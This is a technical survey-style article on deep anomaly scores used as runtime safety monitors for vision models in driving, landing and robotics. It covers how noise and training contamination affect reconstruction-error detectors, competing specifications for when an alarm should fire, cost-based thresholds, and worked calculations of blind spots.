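# Deep anomaly scores under noise and data corruption, and their use as runtime safeguards

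## What an anomaly score is and how it guards a deployed model

Anomaly detection finds the items in a dataset that do not resemble the rest. A deep anomaly detector uses a neural network trained on ordinary examples, called normal data, to give each new input an anomaly score, which is higher the less the input resembles those examples. Banks use anomaly detection to find fraud, and factories use it to find damaged parts. The score can also help guard another machine-learning model. A network that steers a car or finds a runway returns an answer for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the answer itself may not show that it is unreliable. An anomaly score computed on the same image can provide that warning, but a dirty lens or fading light may raise the score as much as unfamiliar content does.

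### One frame, from camera to fallback

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes SelfOracle, an alarm of this sort for simulated cars. The car's own network imitates a human driver by turning each frame from the centre camera into a steering angle. SelfOracle takes the same frame and does not interfere with the steering network.

The frame goes into an autoencoder, a network in two halves. The encoder squeezes the frame into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds a whole frame from that list. The list is the bottleneck, and the count of numbers in it is the bottleneck dimension. Since the list cannot hold everything, training pushes the network to keep what frames of normal driving have in common. A sunny stretch of road should therefore come back nearly intact, and heavy rain at night should come back badly. The score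 is the mean squared difference between the frame and its copy:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here x is the frame, x̂ the copy, and n the number of pixel values, counting each colour channel separately.

Using an anomaly score to raise an alarm requires a threshold, the value above which the alarm goes off. To set one, Stocco and Calzana fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the scores of frames from nominal driving. The builder then decides what share of normal frames may trigger the alarm and reads the matching score off the curve. In their worked example, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, giving a mean score of about 0.038. A builder who accepts one false alarm per hundred normal frames gets a threshold of about 0.065.

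One odd frame seldom matters to a moving car, so SelfOracle averages the scores of several successive frames and compares the average with the threshold. If the average is too high, the human driver or an automatic procedure is meant to bring the car to a safe state. Stocco and Calzana ran the detector only on recorded drives and left the recovery manoeuvre to future work.

Engineers call such a component a runtime monitor. It watches a system in operation and can trigger a protective action. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to older safety engineering, where a monitor compares measured states of the system with rules written by experts. Nobody can write such a rule for the pixels of a landing camera, so monitors for vision models learn their rule from data.

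An alarm can trigger actions other than a stop. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated emergency brake in which an autoencoder checks each object that the detector takes for a pedestrian. If the object's anomaly score exceeds 0.004, the system rejects it, so that the car does not brake for a cone or a sphere. A false alarm can therefore keep the car from braking for a real person, whereas in SelfOracle it somewhat reduces comfort. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025), an alarm makes the robot system search for a new plan that is safe in the changed surroundings.

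### Counting hits and false alarms

At a given threshold, an alarm's detection rate is the share of inputs it flags among those it should flag, and its false alarm rate is the share it flags among those it should let pass. Stocco and Calzana measured both on 72 simulated drives, with three steering networks on three tracks. Some drives kept to the conditions of the training data, while others added darkness, rain, snow or fog that grew and faded as the car went around the track. An alarm counted as a detection if it went off during a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

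With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, a variational autoencoder caught the most such windows, 405 of 526 (77%). This type of autoencoder encodes a frame as a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. Its false alarm rate was 4.6% in nominal driving, close to the 5% expected from the fitted curve, and 12% in the altered weather and light. The extra alarms came from stretches where the image had changed but the car still drove acceptably, and researchers disagree about whether such alarms are mistakes.

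Many papers report neither rate and instead give the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold a builder chooses, it can be badly misleading. Stocco and Calzana also tried a recurrent network that predicts each frame from the frames before it. Its AUROC was 91.5%, close to the variational autoencoder's 92.4%, but at the 5% setting it caught only 10% of the windows because its fitted threshold was far too high.

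An anomaly score that ranks images well by how unusual they are may still not identify the dangerous ones, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input and fail on a familiar one. In the driving system examined in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), novelty scores computed from the images gave almost no information about the planner's errors.

### Four families of score

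Reconstruction error is only one way to compute an anomaly score. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) groups deep detectors into reconstruction, generative and one-class approaches. Dario and colleagues add scores computed from the monitored model's outputs, which makes four families for practical purposes.

A detector based on *reconstruction error* compresses the input, rebuilds it and measures how far the copy is from the original. This method assumes that a network trained only on normal data will rebuild anything else poorly.

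Likelihood-based scores use a generative model that learns a probability density over normal data. The density should be large where such data are common and small where they are rare. The score is usually the negative logarithm of the density at the input, so improbable inputs score high.

*Distance in feature space.* A network summarises the input as a list of features. The score is the distance from these features to those of the normal training data. The detector may measure the distance to the nearest few training examples, to the centre of a sphere drawn around the training data, or to the training mean, accounting for how the features vary together (the Mahalanobis distance).

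If the deployed model is already a classifier, an anomaly score can be computed from its output. The simplest such score is high when the largest class probability is low. This takes almost no computation, but it needs a classifier with labelled classes, and classifiers are often very confident when they are wrong.

### Noise while learning and noise while running

Noise is random variation added to an input's values. Corruption is any degradation that leaves the subject of the input unchanged, such as noise, blur, fog, compression or missing values. A lasting change in recording conditions, such as a new camera or a move from day to night, causes a nuisance shift, which the literature usually calls covariate shift. In semantic novelty, or semantic shift, the subject itself is new. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with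 a model trained to recognise cats and dogs. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, because the right label is still "dog". A fox is a semantic shift, however much it looks like a dog. Both are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are not drawn from the training data's distribution.

Corruption can reach the detector at two different moments, with different effects. At run time, it changes the score of the current input. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give examples such as cameras that begin to blur, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and more rain or fog than the designers had allowed for. A calculation using SelfOracle's example shows the effect on a reconstruction score. Suppose that independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² is added to every pixel value,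 and that the decoder returns the same reconstruction as before. The expected score then rises by exactly σ². An average frame, which scores 0.038, would reach the threshold of 0.065 with a noise variance of about 0.027, even though the road itself has not changed. A real autoencoder's reconstruction would also change somewhat, so the true rise may be larger or smaller.

If the training data contain anomalies or damaged records, the detector may learn to treat similar examples as normal and give true anomalies lower scores. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which autoencoders easily reconstructed the anomalies in their training data. If the threshold is set from the same contaminated scores, a few very high ones will also raise it. Contamination affects other kinds of detectors too. In the experiments on tabular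 data in *ICLAD* (2026), DTE-NP and LUNAR performed well after training on clean normal data but much worse after training on contaminated data. Training contamination therefore tends to cause missed anomalies, while run-time noise tends to cause false alarms, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

Random corruption is also a different problem from adversarial perturbation, in which an attacker chooses a change to the input that keeps its anomaly score below the threshold. ISO 21448, the automotive safety standard that Borg and colleagues discuss, does not cover such attacks.

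### "Unsupervised", and the claim of 2019

How exposed a detector is to contamination depends on what its builder knew about the training data, but the terms for this are used inconsistently. *FoMo-0D* (2024) distinguishes them clearly. A supervised detector learns from examples labelled normal or anomalous. An unsupervised detector learns from an unlabelled mixture of both. A semi-supervised or one-class detector learns only from normal examples, and anomalies first appear when it is in use. The name "semi-supervised" is awkward because elsewhere in machine learning it means that some examples of every class are labelled.

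Many papers nevertheless call detectors "unsupervised" when they learn from normal data only. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) says that the literature "frequently misclassifies" methods in this way. Stocco and Calzana, for example, call SelfOracle unsupervised, but its autoencoders learn only from drives under nominal conditions, and somebody had to know that the conditions were nominal, which is a kind of label. Readers therefore have to check what an "unsupervised" detector was trained on before drawing any conclusion about noise.

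Chalapathy and Chawla (2019), in their survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection*, wrote that unsupervised techniques are "very sensitive to noise, and data corruptions" and often less accurate than supervised or semi-supervised ones. They also wrote that an autoencoder's degree of compression often needs tuning for good results. The need for tuning is plausible. Borg and colleagues limited their bottleneck to 1,024 numbers, about one for every thirty input values, to save GPU memory, and a size chosen for that reason isn't necessarily the best for detecting anomalies.

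Chalapathy and Chawla offer little support for the first point, and attach no citation or experiment to it. Elsewhere in the survey, they make three related claims. In a passage on ensembles, they call deep networks sensitive to noise in the input data, citing a 2016 paper by Kim and colleagues. This remark is about deep networks in general and, if anything, refers to run-time noise. They also write that noisy training data degrade the performance of autoencoders, citing Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), which concerns training-time noise. Finally, they argue that most unsupervised detectors are less robust to noisy data because these methods must make prior assumptions about how anomalies are distributed. The word "noise" in the first point could refer to any of these. Chalapathy and Chawla don't specify its type or amount, or quantify "very sensitive".

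The term "unsupervised" is also used loosely. Chalapathy and Chawla call autoencoders the core of all unsupervised deep detectors, but they also describe training autoencoders on normal data alone as a common semi-supervised practice. The same network can therefore count as either unsupervised or semi-supervised in their comparison.

Hodge and colleagues still made this claim in 2025, arguing that unsupervised methods are sensitive to noise because they often rely on assumptions about the data that may not hold. But they found semi-supervised methods sensitive too, for instance when a training set assumed to be clean contains anomalies, so by their account the weakness is not specific to unsupervised detectors.

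The 2019 sentence is best read historically, as a reasonable suspicion about the detectors of its day, stated too vaguely to be right or wrong. Making it precise requires at least two experiments. In one, the experimenter adds anomalies or damaged records to the training set, tests on clean inputs and measures the detection rate. In the other, the experimenter keeps the training set clean, corrupts the test inputs and looks first at the false alarm rate.

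## Deciding which inputs should raise the alarm

Before counting false alarms on corrupted inputs, an experimenter needs a specification of which inputs the detector should flag. Without one, calling the detector "fragile" has no definite meaning, because an alarm in fog may be a malfunction or may be what the builder wanted.

Researchers have not agreed on which inputs should raise the alarm. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) notes that some studies count every altered image of a known subject as normal, others count all of them as anomalies, and a more recent proposal classifies them based on the guarded model's own prediction. Under a *novelty specification*, the alarm should flag only new kinds of subject. Under a *distribution specification*, it should flag every out-of-distribution input, including familiar subjects in unfamiliar weather. Under an *error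 specification*, it should flag the inputs that the guarded model will get wrong, whatever the cause.

Suppose a model trained only in clear weather receives 1,000 foggy frames of familiar subjects. It gets 700 right and 300 wrong, and the monitor flags all 1,000.

| Specification | Frames that deserve an alarm | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Distribution | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
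| Error | 300 | 300 | 700 |

Every row uses the same monitor, scores and threshold, yet the monitor's performance ranges from useless to perfect depending on the specification. A monitor that ignored fog and flagged nothing would make no mistakes under the novelty specification but would miss all 300 errors under the error specification. The proportions are realistic. In the thickest fog that Dario and colleagues simulated, their runway detector failed on 29.3% of frames, while one of their monitors flagged about 95% of all frames.

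### The argument that anomaly scores are fragile

The argument rests on three premises: corruption leaves the subject of an input unchanged, the alarm should depend on the subject, and the score depends on the corruption instead. If all three hold, corruption makes a detector raise false alarms.

Corruption, by definition, leaves the subject of an image unchanged. This holds for mild corruption but fails when the corruption is extreme. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show a photograph of a dog brightened so strongly that they ask whether it is still a dog.

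There is good evidence that anomaly scores respond to corruption. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 photographs of 637 classes missing from ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose the new photographs to resemble the old ones in everything but subject, and compared them with images of familiar classes in a different style. When images from the two collections were at similar visual distances from their nearest ImageNet-1K photographs, modern detectors reacted more strongly to the restyled familiar classes than to the new ones. In one case, zooming on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but moved the image almost 40% towards the novel end of the ranking under two modern scores.

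In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and blur, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detectors that rely on stored statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of about 50%, no better than guessing.

Whether the alarm *should* follow an image's subject depends on the alarm's purpose, which experiments on scores cannot settle. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) make the best case that it should. Their full-spectrum definition counts an image of a known class as in-distribution even if its lighting, contrast, viewpoint or style has changed, and only an unknown class makes an image out-of-distribution. They argue that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, so an alarm that rejects every altered image works against the model it guards. In one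 of their test cases, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from one source of chest X-rays. It must also work on X-rays from other hospitals and machines, and the alarm should go off only for something like a bone X-ray or a CT scan.

They also propose a score to match, called SEM, which is high for familiar subjects:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here x stands for features from a network's last layers, which reflect both subject and style, and xₙ stands for simple statistics of its first layer, which mostly reflect style. The subtraction cancels the style only if subject and style vary independently, which is an assumption. Still, the attempt shows that sensitivity to corruption depends on the score, and that a builder can try to design a score without it.

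Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) add two reasons for the full-spectrum view in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not mark a blurry dog as something unknown. Second, a classifier usually withholds its answer when the alarm goes off, so needless alarms discard good answers. The second reason is weaker when the classifier is often wrong. In their full-spectrum test, a standard classifier got 54% of the known-class images right, compared with 76% of the unaltered ones, and a perfect full-spectrum monitor would let through the wrong answers on the remaining 46%.

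Guérin and colleagues give a clearer example of corruption breaking the guarded model. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A classifier that was 93.7% accurate on the original images fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. Most of the brightened images still show their subjects, so under the novelty specification the monitor should not raise an alarm, even at a factor of four, where the classifier is wrong more often than right.

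The premise that the alarm should depend only on an image's subject is false for a safety monitor, then, but reasonable for other purposes. New-class detection is also used to collect new examples for labelling, and a thousand foggy pictures of known objects would only waste the annotators' time. The fragility argument is sound for that kind of detector. A safety monitor can fairly be called fragile only when its score rises on corrupted inputs that the model handles well, as with the ostrich, or stays low on inputs that the model gets wrong.

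### Flagging the model's errors

Guérin and colleagues state the error specification formally. If f is the guarded model and Ω(x) the true answer for input x, the model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor flags everything outside this set, and they call the task out-of-model-scope detection. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) likewise proposes judging an input by whether the deployed model can handle it rather than by what changed in the image.

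The strongest evidence for the proposal comes from Guérin and colleagues, who simulated a perfect distribution alarm, which nobody can build in practice, by flagging every image known to come from a foreign or altered test set. They used 27 test sets covering novel classes, corruptions and adversarial attacks, with two network designs for each. Even when the foreign images all belonged to novel classes, the perfect alarm typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also failed on some ordinary images. When the images were corrupted or adversarial, the alarm missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

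A novelty alarm misses a larger share of errors when novel images are rarer, and that share may be far larger in operation. If a classifier gets 93.7% of familiar images right and one image in a hundred is novel, ten thousand images produce about 724 errors, of which 100 come from novel subjects. A perfect novelty alarm would miss the other 624, or 86% of all errors.

Changing the specification also changes which detector looks best. Among the six monitors that Guérin and colleagues compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the model's errors, but it did not lead when they counted out-of-distribution inputs instead. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that studies of error detection agree that no modern detector beats the simple score based on the largest class probability.

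Engineers can check the error specification only on inputs whose right answer they know, and they must check it again whenever the guarded model changes, since the new model will fail on different inputs. As *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out, a classifier often gets some of its own training examples wrong, and under this specification those should raise an alarm even though they are familiar.

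A subtler problem is that an input counts as safe even when the model is right by luck. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses almost the same name, "out-of-model-scope", for a different test. Its monitor checks whether the network's internal representation contains the features that the output is known to rely on. If they are missing, the system should discard the prediction, even if it is correct.

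### The precautionary case

There is a serious argument for flagging everything unfamiliar, even though it looks crude by comparison. In the fog example, nobody knew that 700 answers were correct until someone counted them. Until then, the builder had evidence of how the model performed only in clear weather. Hodge and colleagues similarly point out that the claims in a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, hold only for the operating conditions it specifies. An alarm for unfamiliar conditions therefore marks where the evidence ends. It also needs no labelled errors and can act before the guarded model has processed the input. Dario and colleagues defend this kind of alarm as a precaution and think a high rejection rate is tolerable because severe corruption is rare, but that defence fails for a system that encounters fog every week.

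A more basic problem is deciding where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues' classifier still got 80% of images right at a brightness factor of two, and they see no principled way to decide whether such images are inside or outside the distribution. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces this yes-or-no decision with degrees. It measures how far a test image is from its nearest training image, separately for subject and appearance, and divides each distance into eight levels.

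Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as out-of-distribution if some region holds nearly all of its probability and almost none of the training distribution's. This definition applies to whole distributions, so it cannot determine whether a single hazy frame is out-of-distribution. Read literally, it also implies that thick fog is out-of-distribution whenever the training data contained none, although Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution.

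It can also be unclear which inputs count as novel. If a classifier was trained only on dogs and vehicles, a cat could count as a new class or as another animal. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet's labels to keep such cases out of their collection. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes by hand to exclude look-alikes, such as violas, which are hard to tell from violins in a photograph.

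### Separate monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues give different monitors different jobs instead of choosing one specification for everything. They start from the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the system. For their runway detector, the runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, it must be daylight with clear weather, and the aircraft must be inside a cone that reaches three nautical miles from the runway. A design-domain monitor checks rules like these, often using other sensors such as satellite positioning.

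In this scheme, an out-of-distribution monitor handles inputs that satisfy the rules but differ from the training images. It examines only the input, not the guarded model. An out-of-model-scope monitor examines the model's internal features or output, and engineers judge it by the errors it catches.

The scheme makes some alarms easier to judge. For example, the design domain excludes fog, so a foggy frame should in principle raise an alarm even if the detector finds the runway. In practice, Dario and colleagues' design-domain monitor had no weather data and checked only the aircraft's position and attitude, so the monitor that examined the image had to detect fog. The original training set did not match the design domain either. Only 64% of its images fell inside the landing cone, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest.

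Hodge and colleagues draw a similar distinction for a European car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's design domain, whereas a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings its developers chose. More data would help with the rare sign, but the badly learned one may need only better training, so it helps engineers to know which of these caused an alarm.

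The scheme is less convincing where it ties a monitor's purpose to the signals it examines. Guérin and colleagues treat out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope detection as two ways to evaluate the same monitor, which seems right. For example, SelfOracle computes its score from the camera frame alone, but Stocco and colleagues evaluated it by whether it predicted crashes and departures from the road.

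### Writing the specification

Guérin and colleagues mention a definition that avoids most of the ambiguity. Under it, a *set* of inputs is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on that set falls below a limit the user chooses. This definition cannot be used to classify a single image, but it suggests a procedure.

The engineers first list the corruptions they expect, each on a measurable scale such as visibility in metres. They must also define an error. Dario and colleagues count a frame as wrong if the detector misses the runway or reports a spurious one, and they accept a predicted box only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. Under the usual requirement of 50%, fewer frames would count as errors, so the detector would look more reliable and fewer alarms would seem justified.

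Next, the engineers corrupt labelled images at each severity and measure the model's error rate e(s). Let M be the cost of an error that passes unflagged and F the cost of a needless alarm. If an alarm prevents the harm that the error would have done, flagging every input of severity s is worthwhile when

e(s) · M > (1 − e(s)) · F, that is, when e(s) > F / (F + M).

In the fog example, flagging all 1,000 frames pays if an unflagged error costs more than 7/3 times as much as a needless alarm. Applied to the brightness figures of Guérin and colleagues, the rule gives different answers for different costs:

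| Brightness factor | Error rate | Alarm if M = 9F | Alarm if M = F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 6.3% | no | no |
| 2 | 19.6% | yes | no |
| 3 | 44.8% | yes | no |
| 4 | 62.1% | yes | yes |

Each type of corruption needs its own severity limit for raising the alarm. Between the lowest and highest severities that Dario and colleagues tested, their detector's error rate rose from 24% to 29% in fog, but from 32% to 82% under random noise.

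Novel subjects need a separate entry in the specification. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes detecting an unknown category, such as a bicycle, from detecting a change such as night, when the categories are familiar but performance may drop. A classifier cannot be right about a class it has no label for, so its specification can require an alarm for every novel subject. A runway detector, however, may still work well beside an unfamiliar building, so engineers have to measure the effect of novelty on it, as they do for fog.

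The cost rule treats all inputs of the same severity alike. A monitor that could identify the 300 foggy frames the model gets wrong would avoid 700 needless alarms. A severity limit therefore makes most sense when the score reflects how thick the fog is but doesn't predict which frames the model will get wrong.

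## Choosing reconstruction error as the score

Reconstruction error is a natural first candidate for the score because it needs neither labels nor access to the guarded model, and an engineer can inspect the reconstruction to see which part of the input the autoencoder failed to rebuild. But it can produce both false alarms and missed anomalies. Noise that a person would barely notice can push almost every normal image over the threshold, while some inputs unlike anything in the training data score lower than normal ones.

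### How noise adds up

The effect of noise is easiest to calculate for a linear autoencoder, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Once fully trained, it does the same job as principal component analysis. It keeps the input's position along the d directions in which the training data vary most and discards its position along the others. An input with D values therefore has D − d discarded directions, and its reconstruction error is the sum of its squared components along them. SelfOracle divides this sum by D to get its score, which rescales the threshold but doesn't change which inputs are flagged.

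Suppose that in clean normal inputs the amount along each discarded direction has mean zero and variance τ². Now add independent noise of variance σ² to every input value. If the noise is Gaussian, it has the same variance in every direction and is independent between directions. The part along the d kept directions appears in the copy as well as in the input, so it cancels. The part along the discarded directions stays in the error, and the expected score rises

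from (D − d)τ² to (D − d)(τ² + σ²).

If the clean amounts are also independent and Gaussian, the standard deviation of the clean scores is τ²√(2(D − d)). The expected score grows in proportion to the number of discarded directions, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. In a large image, the clean scores therefore lie close together relative to their mean, just below the threshold, and a small contribution from every discarded direction can raise nearly all of them above it.

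For example, a 28 by 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has D = 784. If the autoencoder keeps d = 32 directions and leaves a clean residual of τ = 0.10 in each of the other 752, clean images score 7.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.39. A threshold of about 8.45 passes 99% of them.

| Noise σ | In grey levels out of 255 | Mean score | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
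| 0 | 0 | 7.52 | 1% |
| 0.03 | 8 | 8.20 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 9.40 | 98% |

At σ = 0.05, the noise is half as large as the residual that the autoencoder leaves on clean images, yet the alarm goes off almost every time. Larger images trigger it more often. Noise raises the score by √((D − d)/2) · σ²/τ² standard deviations of the clean score, which is about 1.7 for σ = 0.03. With ten times as many discarded directions and the same τ, the rise would be about 5.5, and more than 99% of the images would raise an alarm. Keeping more directions reduces D − d, but it also changes what the model can copy, so sensitivity to noise is not enough to determine the choice of d.

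If the engineers know the camera's noise level σ, for example from its gain setting, they can correct for it by subtracting (D − d)σ² from the score. At σ = 0.05, this would cut the share of flagged images from 98% to about 3%. However, the noise estimate has to be accurate. If the engineers used 0.04 when the true value was 0.05, about 30% of the images would still be flagged.

### Why real thresholds are looser

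These figures understate the performance of most real detectors, because the calculation assumes that every normal image has the same expected error. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022) point out in *ARES* that anyone who uses the squared error as a score implicitly makes the same assumption. The squared error ranks inputs exactly as a likelihood would if all residuals came from one Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance.

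They tested the assumption by training an autoencoder on all ten digits in MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. An error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8, and errors also varied considerably among images of the same digit. A single threshold high enough to accept clean 8s is far above the error of a typical 1, so a 1 can become very noisy before it triggers an alarm.

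A small change to the linear example shows the size of this effect. Suppose half of the normal images are easy to copy, with τ = 0.08, and half are hard, with τ = 0.12. The threshold that passes 99% of clean images rises from 8.45 to about 12.0. Noise of 0.03 now triggers false alarms on about 10% of images instead of 27%, and noise of 0.05 on about 43% instead of 98%. Nearly all of these alarms come from the hard half. The average score of the easy images would reach the threshold only at noise of about 0.10.

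The same slack hides real anomalies. Goodge and colleagues give the example of a factory that is busy on weekdays and silent on weekends. A little activity on a Sunday is suspicious, but it adds so little to the error that a threshold suited to weekdays misses it.

Their remedy, ARES, compares each input's reconstruction error with the errors of similar training examples. It finds the training examples whose compressed versions are nearest to that of the new input, and subtracts their median error from the new input's own. A second term raises the score if the new input's compressed version lies in a region where training examples are sparse. ARES works with an autoencoder that is already trained, but it has to store the compressed version and error of every training example and search them for each new input. Goodge and colleagues report that, on a range of benchmarks, ARES detected anomalies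 better than the methods they compared it with.

This correction can cause more false alarms in a detector that should ignore noise, though. Suppose it works perfectly in the example with easy and hard images, so that it measures each image's score from the clean average of its kind. With the threshold reset to pass 99% of clean images, noise of 0.05 would trigger false alarms on about 92% of images, up from 43%. The correction makes the score more sensitive to small anomalies on easy images, and noise on an easy image looks like a small anomaly.

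### Inputs that are too easy to copy

Some corruptions lower the score. Suppose haze pulls every pixel towards the average training image, leaving a fraction c of the original contrast. A linear autoencoder reconstructs the average image perfectly, so the residual shrinks with the contrast. The expected score falls to c²(D − d)τ², which at half contrast is a quarter of its clean value.

The effects of haze and noise on the score can cancel out. In the original linear example, noise of about 0.044 alone would push 86% of images over the threshold. If haze also reduced the contrast of those images by 10% before the noise was added, their scores would have the same distribution as those of clean images.

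*Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in real mist. The team flew a drone through a factory lit almost entirely by the drone's spotlight, and made mist with a fog machine. They trained autoencoders on 4,816 normal frames and tested them on 6,001 frames, 53% of which showed either mist or a signalling tape stretched between two walls. The frames were 512 by 512 pixels, but the autoencoder accepted only 64 by 64. One version therefore shrank the whole frame to that size. The others shrank it less or not at all, cut out patches at random positions, and combined the patches' errors.

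The table gives the AUROC for both factory anomalies and for puddles in a separate set of frames from a ground robot in university corridors.

| Anomaly | Whole frame, shrunk 8× | Patches, shrunk 4× | Patches, shrunk 2× | Patches at full resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 95% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Tape | 48% | 17% | 30% | 25% |
| Puddles | 63% | 81% | 78% | 72% |

At full resolution, the detector almost always scored misty frames as less anomalous than normal ones. Mantegazza and colleagues explain that a small patch of a misty frame has little contrast, so the autoencoder can easily reconstruct it. The whole-frame version detected mist well because it could not reconstruct the mist's large-scale shape.

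Using the whole frame therefore helps detect mist but loses detail. The whole-frame version did no better than guessing on the tape, and worse than the patch versions on puddles. A builder could run two versions side by side, or add a second, lower threshold and also raise an alarm when the reconstruction error falls below it. This would catch most of the mist at full resolution, but it would also flag plain normal frames.

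Another remedy is to correct for contrast. *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data* (2019) reports that low-contrast images otherwise get low residuals. Its method stretches the input and its copy so that the darkest value in each becomes 0 and the brightest becomes 1 before comparing them. Stretching also amplifies noise. At half contrast, noise of 0.03 would count as 0.06, enough in the linear example to flag nearly every image. Correcting the whole frame also doesn't help with flat patches inside it. Mantegazza and colleagues standardised the brightness and contrast of their frames before cutting out the patches, and the patch versions still scored mist as less anomalous than normal frames.

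Simple shapes can have the same effect as low contrast. In Barker, Bhowmik and colleagues' *Robust Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection via Adversarially Learned Continuous Noise Corruption*, a variational autoencoder trained on every digit except 1 reached an AUROC of only 10% at detecting 1s, which are little more than single strokes. The AUROC was also 10% when 9 was the unseen digit, so simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. A 9 is more complicated, but it shares strokes with 4 and 7, which the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct.

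### Zero error far from the training data

A plain image scores low because there is little in it to reconstruct incorrectly. Bouman and Heskes prove that an arbitrarily extreme input can also have zero reconstruction error.

Their proof starts with principal component analysis. Write the input as a row of D numbers, with the training average already subtracted, and let V be the matrix whose d columns are the kept directions. These columns have length one and are at right angles to one another, so VᵀV is the identity matrix I. The copy of an input x is xVVᵀ. Now choose any row c of d numbers and construct the input a = cVᵀ. Its copy is

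aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the error is zero. The input a is as long as c, and c can have any length. To get far away from every training example, one starts at the outer edge of the training data, as seen along the kept directions, and moves outwards. The proof carries over to fully trained linear autoencoders because their encoder and decoder together perform the same projection.

A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that all training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that the autoencoder keeps only the position along the diagonal. It reconstructs the point (1000, 1000) exactly, so that point scores zero, while (0.5, 0.6), which is right next to the training data, scores 0.005. Reconstruction error measures the distance to the line, regardless of how far along the line the point is.

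*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes a desirable reconstruction error as one that increases when the probability density of the training data falls. Ordinary training does not enforce this, because it lowers the error on training examples without requiring it to stay high on other inputs.

Autoencoders used in practice are non-linear, so Bouman and Heskes tested whether the problem persists in them. They trained autoencoders with a single number in the bottleneck on small two-dimensional datasets drawn from one cluster (100 points), two clusters (100 points each) or a curve (100 points). Some networks used ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Far outside the data, no further ReLU unit switches on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and can keep copying its input. Bouman and Heskes found large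 regions well outside the data where reconstruction was almost perfect. In the single-cluster case, the error there was lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied.

Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did not have this problem at the outer edge. When the data formed two clusters, however, the error in a band between them was lower than for many normal points. Sigmoid units also make deep networks harder to train.

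For images, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with only two numbers in the bottleneck. They decoded a grid of bottleneck values into images, passed each image through the autoencoder, and measured its error. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. In a second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image was 1.61. Any threshold that accepts normal digits would also accept these two images.

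The experiments show that such blind spots exist in real networks, but not how often ordinary anomalies fall into them. Bouman and Heskes searched specifically for these images, which the autoencoder's own decoder generated. The blind spots did not appear with every choice of digits or every random starting point, and some vanished after one round of training and came back in the next. One low-error region away from most of the training data contained slanted 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept.

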